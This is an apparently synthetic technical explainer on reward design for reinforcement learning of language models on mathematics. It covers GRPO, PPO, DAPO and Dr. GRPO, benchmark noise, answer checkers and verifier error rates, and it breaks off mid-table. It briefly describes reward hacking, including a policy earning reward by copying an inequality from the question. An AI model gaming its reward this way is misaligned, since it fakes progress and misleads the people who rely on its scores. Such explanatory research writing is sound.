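# Reward signals for reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning

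## How a reward changes a language model

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program tries something, receives a reward (a number that rates the attempt), and becomes more likely to do whatever earned high rewards. To train a language model on mathematics, researchers have it write several solutions to a problem. Something outside the model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that solutions like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The model doesn't need worked solutions to copy, which is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce solutions written by people or other models.

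The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward depended only on the final answer and the layout of the response. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A reward can come from a fixed rule that compares the final answer with an answer key (an exact-match reward), a model trained on pairwise preferences, a learned score for whole solutions or single steps, a grader of proofs, or a signal that needs no answer key. A verifier is any program or model that judges whether a response is correct. When a check such as exact match supplies the reward, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training loop is much the same for all these rewards.

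### One training step

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. In each training step, the training program draws a batch of problems, and the policy writes a group of complete solutions, called rollouts, for each problem. The scorer gives every rollout a reward. The program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than some baseline, and the optimiser uses them to update the weights. The updated policy then gets the next batch. In the DeepSeek run, each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

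Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the update to a product of two factors. With the advantage as the score, it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

where θ stands for the weights and π for the policy. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. The advantage A decides whether to go that way or the opposite way, and how far. If a solution gets a single score, everything the reward can teach about that solution has to pass through this one number.

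Research on mathematical reasoning commonly computes the advantage with GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The baseline is the group's own average, and the formula divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a problem, and the two that reach the right answer get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) divides by the group size G when computing the standard deviation, which gives 0.433 here. Each correct rollout then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 gives +1.62 and −0.54, which makes no substantive difference.) Every token receives the value of its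 whole rollout, so a detour or lucky slip in a correct rollout receives +1.73, and five good steps before a bad sixth in a wrong rollout receive −0.58.

Rarer outcomes get advantages of larger magnitude. If one rollout of eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are right, the single failure gets −2.65.

The advantages also depend only on differences within the group, so rewards of 10 and 9 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. This is convenient for right-or-wrong scoring but less so for a scorer that gives fractional scores. After division by the standard deviation, eight rollouts with scores between 0.70 and 0.71 have advantages about as large as those of a group that was half right and half wrong. Some training programs guard against the extreme case, in which the scores are nearly identical. *StructReward* (2026), which concerns problems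 with images, excludes from the update any group whose standard deviation is below 0.0001.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Nothing is lost if the policy has already mastered the problem. On a hard problem the policy still has much to learn, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with uniform scores contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however many of its rollouts were wrong. A problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts yields a mixed group of eight only about 8% of the time. With 64 rollouts per problem, the number DeepSeekMath used, the figure is 47%. How much the policy learns from the same reward therefore depends on how well the problems fit its ability and on how many rollouts the trainer can run.

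### PPO, clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The two methods differ mainly in the baseline. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from each point in the text, and the advantage is the reward minus that prediction. For language models, the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a value for every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. DeepSeek's researchers gave both as reasons for using the group average instead.

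Both algorithms limit how far one batch can push the policy. Rollouts are expensive, so trainers often take several updates from the same batch, and after the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. The algorithms track the gap with a ratio ρ for each token, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and they maximise

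$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With a negative advantage, this happens once the probability falls to 0.8 times its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other safeguard. DeepSeek used a much looser limit, ε = 10, in one stage of training its language model R1, and reported that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens while a high one risks instability.

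Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Throughout the run, the KL penalty subtracts β times the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The value of β varies widely, from 0.04 for DeepSeekMath to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400-step run, the researchers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end, and its error rose as training continued. Those experiments trained models from scratch and tied the policy to its own recent version, so they are weak evidence about large pretrained models.

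The penalty is also meant to limit reward hacking, which is raising the reward without improving what the reward was intended to measure. The optimiser uses only the scores, so if a kind of wrong solution scores well, training makes it more probable, just as it would a correct one. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because they had found such models vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training.

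### The benchmarks

A rising reward is therefore not enough to show that a policy has got better at mathematics, so researchers test the policy on separate problems with known answers. Nearly every paper uses the same few sets of problems.

GSM8K is the easiest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it from about 8,500 school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Each takes two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one, the solver works out how many cans are left from three 12-packs of soda after six people at a party have drunk some. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

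MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, graded from level 1 to level 5. Each solution ends with a boxed answer that a program can compare with the key. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that reaching 40% by size alone would take about 10³⁵ parameters. Less than three years later, DeepSeekMath reached 51.7% with 7 billion parameters. Many papers now report results on MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems that takes less compute to run.

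The AMC and the AIME are competitions for American high-school students, and the AMC is the easier of the two. The usual AMC benchmark, from 2023, has 40 problems. The AIME consists of two 15-problem exams each year. Its answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so checking them automatically is almost trivial.

By late 2026 the strongest models have saturated all of these benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to its ceiling. The AIME now meets both conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three open models at 97.1%, 97.7% and 99.2% on the 2026 exams, a spread of less than one problem in 30. GSM8K was saturated first, and GPT-4 already scored 92.0% on it in DeepSeekMath's comparison from early 2024. The problems in MATH's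 hardest level are about as difficult as those on the AIME, so testing a model on MATH or the AMC adds little information if it already solves nearly all of a new AIME.

The evaluation platform MathArena has retired the AIME from its active suite. But in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, who run the platform, still consider such competitions useful for testing smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods. An experiment on rewards needs a policy with room to improve and many training runs, which few university groups could afford on a frontier model. In the AIME table of the original *MathArena* paper (2025), at least nine models scored above 90%, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 68.3%. Models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters often score much lower.

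Researchers prefer the newest AIME because older ones leak into training data. In one example from *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet, on a low effort setting, correctly answered two problems from 2025 in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions on the 2026 exams.

### Pass@1, pass@k and noise

Because a policy samples its tokens, it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The policy in the worked example is right a quarter of the time, so its pass@8 is 90%.

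Two policies with the same pass@1 on a benchmark can have very different pass@8. A policy that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures. Training can move a model from the first condition towards the second. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 passes through the data, accuracy with one guess rose almost throughout, while accuracy with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped. That training was supervised, but in reinforcement learning too, a higher pass@1 may mean that the policy can solve new problems, or only that it has become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

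Small benchmarks are also very noisy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in pass@1. On a 30-problem AIME benchmark, each problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each one, its score has a standard deviation of 8.4 points on a single run, 2.6 when averaged over 10 runs, and 1.5 when averaged over 32. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs for this reason, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) averages its AIME figures over 32.

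Averaging cannot make up for the AIME having only 30 problems, nor can it correct for differences in sampling settings or hardware, which shifted scores by several more points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published 1.5-billion-parameter models under uniform conditions, the gains credited to reinforcement learning fell within the starting model's variation across seeds. A claim that one reward beats another by two points on the AIME deserves little weight unless it is based on many samples and, ideally, several training runs.

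### Final accuracy, speed and data

Rewards can be compared on final accuracy, speed and data. Final accuracy is the benchmark score when training ends or stops helping. Speed is the accuracy gained per unit of effort. The choice of unit can change the comparison, because a reward that needs fewer updates may still take more hours if a large model has to read every rollout before scoring it. Data is whatever people had to collect beforehand, which may be problems, answer keys, preference pairs or labels on individual steps. For DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Those figures give the final accuracy and part of the data required, but not the speed.

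A reward that improves a model's accuracy faster than another can still lead to lower final accuracy. The invented numbers below show the accuracy of one policy trained separately with two rewards.

| Updates | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 44% | 35% |
| 200 | 48% | 41% |
| 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 50% | 57% |

An experimenter who stops after 200 updates would find A ahead by seven points, but after 800 updates B is ahead by seven. If scoring makes each update under B take twice as long, B completes only 400 updates in the time A takes to complete 800, and an experimenter who gave both that much time would see a tie.

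Which algorithm does better can depend on how performance is measured. Schulman and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO scored highest on 30 games and ACER on 18 when they were ranked by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning. ACER scored highest on 28 and PPO on 19 when they were ranked by average reward over the last 100 episodes.

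## Exact-match rewards

An exact-match reward is 1 if a rollout's final answer agrees with the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. It is the usual reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from the open training project Tülu 3. It requires only problems with known answers, and a short program can compute it without a second language model. The program must also decide whether two differently written answers are equivalent, which can be difficult.

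### Checking an answer

The prompt usually tells the policy to put its final answer in a box, using LaTeX's \boxed command. A checker then finds that answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the key. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the official checker for the Qwen2.5-Math models, looks for the last box in the response and reads up to the matching brace. If there is no box, it looks for the words "the answer is", and if those are missing too, it takes the last number in the text.

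The next step, normalisation, removes differences that have no mathematical meaning. ModelScope's program deletes spaces, dollar signs and a leading "x =", turns number words into digits, and rewrites both 1/2 and \dfrac{1}{2} as \frac{1}{2}. It also deletes any unit that appears on a long list, which includes metres, apples and soldiers, so "12 apples" becomes 12.

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker, first compares the model's answer and the reference answer as strings, which takes the least compute. If the strings differ, it compares the answers as numbers, to a set precision, and then as algebraic expressions, by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. A difference of zero means the answers are equal, so (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1.

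Exact string matching rejects a response of 0.5 when the key is 1/2, even though the two are equal. HKUST NLP's documentation for its answer checker, *(Math) Evalution*, lists this pair as equal. The reward code in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses Math-Verify if the user has installed it and otherwise only compares strings, so the same rollout could receive a reward of 1 on one machine and 0 on another.

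Intervals are also hard to compare. ModelScope's program compares the endpoints of two intervals but not their brackets, so it accepts [1, 2) when the key is [1, 2]. Math-Verify accepts the response (1, 2) when the key is 1 < x < 2, but not the reverse. Hugging Face made it asymmetric on purpose, because a policy asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question.

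The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the roots 2 and 3, and a policy should be able to list them in either order. Math-Verify compares finite sets element by element, and HKUST NLP's checker has an option for comparing sets. ModelScope's program treats commas as thousands separators and deletes them before comparing numbers. If the reference answer is "2,3" and the response is "3,2", the program compares 23 with 32 and rejects the response. It would accept a response of 23, so the policy would get the wrong reward in both cases.

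*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of these difficulties by using a language model to rewrite each question so that the answer was a whole number. For example, the original answer to one question was 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question explains that the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. A wrong answer can occasionally give the same sum, as 10 − 3√6 does, but comparing two whole numbers is very reliable. The resulting set of about 17,000 problems, DAPO-Math-17K, is public, and other researchers have since trained models on it.

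### Format rewards, length penalties and truncation

Trainers often add other terms to the correctness reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, for example, also depended on the layout of the response. Even small terms can have a large effect, because GRPO standardises rewards within the group. Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, but five follow the required layout and get a bonus of 0.1. GRPO gives those five an advantage of +0.77 each and the other three −1.29. A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. On a problem the policy can't yet solve, the update then depends only on layout, and the total reward can rise for a while without any improvement in mathematics.

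Length penalties work in a similar way. If all eight rollouts in a group are right, their rewards differ only through the length penalty. Yu and colleagues gave a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1 (equivalent to 1 and 0 after standardisation), and subtracted a penalty from very long responses. The penalty was zero up to 16,384 tokens and rose linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stopped. A correct solution of 18,432 tokens therefore earned 0.5.

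Responses cut off at the token limit need a separate rule because they usually have no final answer, so the checker marks them wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues excluded these responses from the update, which raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36% for a policy trained from Qwen2.5-32B. After another change, they added a gradual length penalty, which raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The two rules together added nine points without changing how the program checked answers.

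### When a group carries a signal

With a pure exact-match reward, a group affects the policy only if it contains both right and wrong answers. Let p be the policy's chance of solving the problem and G the number of rollouts. The rollouts are independent, so all of them are right with probability p^G and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

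$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem the policy solves 99% of the time yields as few mixed groups as one it solves 1% of the time. For hard problems, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G × p. Doubling the group size then doubles both the chance of a signal and the number of rollouts in the group. At a success rate of 1%, the trainer needs about 100 rollouts on average to get one mixed group of eight, and larger groups don't reduce that number.

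How often a group carries no signal depends on the problems. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64.

Llama solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0% on none, and Bay and Yearick conclude that these 11.2% would give no signal at any group size. That conclusion is too strong, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Some of the problems Llama never solved are probably very hard for it rather than impossible.

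### Filtering uniform groups

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a version of GRPO that discards these uniform groups, in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong. The trainer samples 16 rollouts for each problem and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Bay and Yearick calculated that 32% of groups of 16 carry no signal. At that rate, the trainer would have to generate about 1.5 groups for each one it keeps. This number rises during training as the policy learns to solve more problems in all 16 rollouts.

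Filtering was the last change that Yu and colleagues made to their recipe, and it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. They added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) identifies the extra sampling that filtering requires as a drawback. But Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed. The time for a batch depends mostly on its few longest responses, and the policy needed fewer steps.

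The filter skips problems that the policy never solves, so it doesn't help the policy learn them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the filter also biases the baseline. If a problem has a success rate of 5%, any group of eight rollouts that passes the filter has at least one right answer, so its average is at least 12.5%. This inflated average makes the advantage of a correct rollout too small. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale of the advantages but doesn't remove the bias.

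DAPO also makes two changes that don't involve the reward. It raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more, and it gives every token in a group equal weight regardless of the length of its response.

### Length and difficulty in Dr. GRPO

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also examine the weight of each token. They identified two distortions in GRPO's formula, removed both, and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

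GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group, which in effect divides each response's advantage among its tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.00116 in a 500-token response but only −0.000116 in a 5,000-token one. Long wrong responses are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and the policy can drift towards long wrong answers. Among correct responses, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

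Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each response's own length. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. This didn't happen with Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter. Some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which researchers had often taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, may have come from dividing by response length. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO.

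Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the other distortion. Dr. GRPO uses only the reward minus the group average. In a group with one right answer out of eight, the right answer gets +0.875 instead of +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 instead of −0.38. In an evenly split group, the advantages are ±0.5 instead of ±1. The advantages shrink more in the lopsided group, so Dr. GRPO gives relatively less weight than GRPO to very easy and very hard problems.

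*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes standard GRPO as putting the most emphasis on problems that are almost decided and the least on contested ones. That is true of the largest single advantages but not of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update from a group with k correct rollouts is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

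Here s̄₊ is the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more probable, and s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO replaces σ with σ². Both methods give the most weight to evenly split groups. In a group of eight rollouts, σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a 7–1 split. If s̄₊ and s̄₋ differ by the same amount in both groups, the 7–1 group's gradient is 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

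It is an open question whether hard problems should get the extra weight. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems with success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO raised it fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. However, the simulation replaced the language model with one adjustable number per problem, so progress on one problem couldn't help or harm another.

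The overall size of the advantages matters less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks them by up to a factor of about three in groups of eight. But *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that AdamW, the optimiser used in most of this work, makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the reward.

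### Mroueh's analysis

Mroueh proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) that, under idealised conditions, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward makes the policy more likely than the reference model to solve a problem.

The analysis takes one problem at a time. Let p_ref be the reference model's chance of solving it, p_n the policy's chance after n rounds of training, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Mroueh's recurrence is easiest to read in terms of odds:

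$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the odds after any round are higher than the reference odds. With p_ref = 10%, β = 1 and a negligible ε, the success rate rises from 10% to 76%, falls to 53%, and settles at about 45%. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference and settle at a higher rate.

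The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is 1 or 0.
- The reference model solves the problem sometimes but not always. If p_ref is zero, it stays zero.
- The KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed reference model, and there is no clipping.
- Each round of training finds the exact optimum of its objective.

Mroueh guarantees convergence only when training starts close enough to the final value and β is large enough. Real training also falls far short of the exact optimum. In Mroueh's experiment, one pass through the GSM8K training problems raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 21% to 37.5% on the test set. With the experiment's β of 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds by at least about 500 million, so an ideal optimiser would have solved nearly every problem that the reference model ever solved. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the change but gives little information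 about its size. Its prediction for p_ref = 0 was more accurate, since the success rate hardly changed on problems that the model had never solved before training.

### Accuracy in training runs

Interest in exact-match training grew rapidly after DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek then applied the same approach to the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47% on the 2024 AIME. When Yu and colleagues tried to reproduce that result with plain GRPO, they got only 30%. Their later method, DAPO, reached 50% with the same base model in half as many steps as DeepSeek had needed. All three Qwen runs used the same kind of reward, so the 20-point gap between plain GRPO and DAPO came from other parts of the training method.

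| Run | Starting model | Training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 10,400 steps of 32 problems | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems, 512 per step | AIME 2024 | near 0% | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH levels 3–5, 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| Mroueh's experiment | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 7,500 problems, one pass | GSM8K | 21% | 37.5% |

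The DAPO figure is an average over 32 samples per problem. The Dr. GRPO figure corresponds to 13 of 30 problems, and the starting figure corresponds to five.

The score before training also depends heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with the DeepSeek-R1 prompt template and 33.1% with no template. Reinforcement learning on a suitable set of problems brought the model to about 40% with any of the templates they tried. An experimenter could therefore report a gain of about 32 points or about 7 for much the same final model. With the DeepSeek-R1 template, most of the gain came from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed. Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random.

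The base model also limits what the reward can achieve. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Llama-3.2-3B, whose pretraining included less mathematics, the gain was minimal. The same reinforcement learning worked much better after they pretrained the model further on mathematical text.

Researchers in 2026 still build on the DAPO recipe. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also from ICML, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base on the 17,000 DAPO problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct boxed answer and 0 otherwise. For the first 60 steps, a copy of the model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning modified one rollout in each group. Wherever the policy chose a token to which the copy assigned a much lower probability, the copy supplied a replacement. The trainer kept the modified rollout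 only if its answer was correct.

With this help, both models improved on the 2024 AIME in fewer steps than with DAPO alone, using the same reward. This fits the group calculation, in which progress on hard problems depends on how soon the model produces a correct rollout. But the method doesn't save compute when training from scratch, because it first needs a DAPO run to produce the copy.

### New solutions or more frequent ones

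Yue and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that RLVR only makes a model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. They used pass@k to compare base models with RLVR-trained versions across several model families and algorithms. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With many attempts, the base models solved more, including some that the trained models no longer solved.

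Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solutions the trained models wrote. They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning in their tests.

An exact-match reward can only strengthen solutions that the policy has already written. If the policy concentrates on one successful approach, it may stop trying others that would have worked on different problems. This is a plausible way for training to raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k.

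In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues object to pass@k because it counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is nonsense. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would get a pass@1,024 of 64%. Base models don't guess that blindly, but bad reasoning can still reach a right answer by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (the written reasoning) and the answer are correct. They conclude that RLVR does promote correct reasoning, although the reward depends only on the answer.

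Exact-match rewards can encourage sound reasoning because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose sound solutions to a problem are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. Sound solutions then earn more reward on average, so training makes them more common, even though an unsound solution that happens to be right still gets the full reward. This effect is weak when guessing is easy or when the policy hardly ever reasons soundly about the problem.

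The objection weakens the evidence from pass@k but doesn't show that trained models can solve problems the base model couldn't. CoT-Pass@K also needs a judge for the reasoning, and that judge can make mistakes. Evidence from the training runs is mixed. Yu and colleagues saw almost no checking or backtracking early in training and plenty later, and they describe these behaviours as entirely new ways of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, so a behaviour that looks new during reinforcement learning may only have been rare before it.

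Mroueh's result supports Yue and colleagues on individual problems, because a success rate of zero stays at zero. But a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a rate of exactly zero is rare. In practice, a problem is out of reach if no correct solution turns up in the number of rollouts that the compute budget allows. Training can bring such problems within reach, because the model uses the same weights for all problems, so progress on easy ones can raise the success rate on harder ones. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, training on GSM8K alone nearly doubled a model's accuracy on much harder benchmarks.

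A curriculum orders the training problems to use this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can take a model beyond what its base model could do. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues measured depends on the choice and order of problems as well as the reward.

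## Errors in the answer check and what they cost

The calculations for exact-match rewards assumed that the verifier is always right. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong responses (false positives) and reject right ones (false negatives). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right responses that it rejects. The damage depends partly on these rates, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

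### How random errors weaken the signal

Errors are random if the chance of one depends only on whether the response is right. On average, a right response then earns 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

$$J = (1-\text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. If r* is the reward a perfect verifier would give and r is the reward the rollout actually gets, then

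$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

The FPR term is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group average removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by J. Random errors therefore shrink the average update but don't change its direction as long as J is positive. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports error rates on MATH-500 from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 ≈ 0.90. A language model used as the verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 ≈ 0.50. If those errors were random, the language model's scores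 would give an average update about half as large as perfect scores would.

That factor is exact for Dr. GRPO, but standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the result. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time. With a perfect verifier and a large group, the standard deviation is 0.30, so the advantages of right and wrong rollouts are 1/0.30 = 3.3 apart. The language model would accept 39% of the rollouts, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49 and a gap of 0.50/0.49 = 1.03, or 31% of the original signal. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, 51% is left, so this verifier weakens the signal most on hard problems.

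False positives also create a training signal where there should be none. If all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, a verifier with an FPR of 33.6% would still give a mix of ones and zeros 96% of the time. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but each one is noise, and DAPO's filter doesn't remove them because it only drops groups whose rewards are all the same.

### How often verifiers err

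*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checker configurations on 4,990 reference answers, about 2,000 of them synthetic. A program rewrote each answer in ways that couldn't change its meaning, such as adding a space or a final full stop, so any rejection was a false negative and nobody had to judge it.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
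| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Three-stage checker using the algebra program SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it couldn't parse (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

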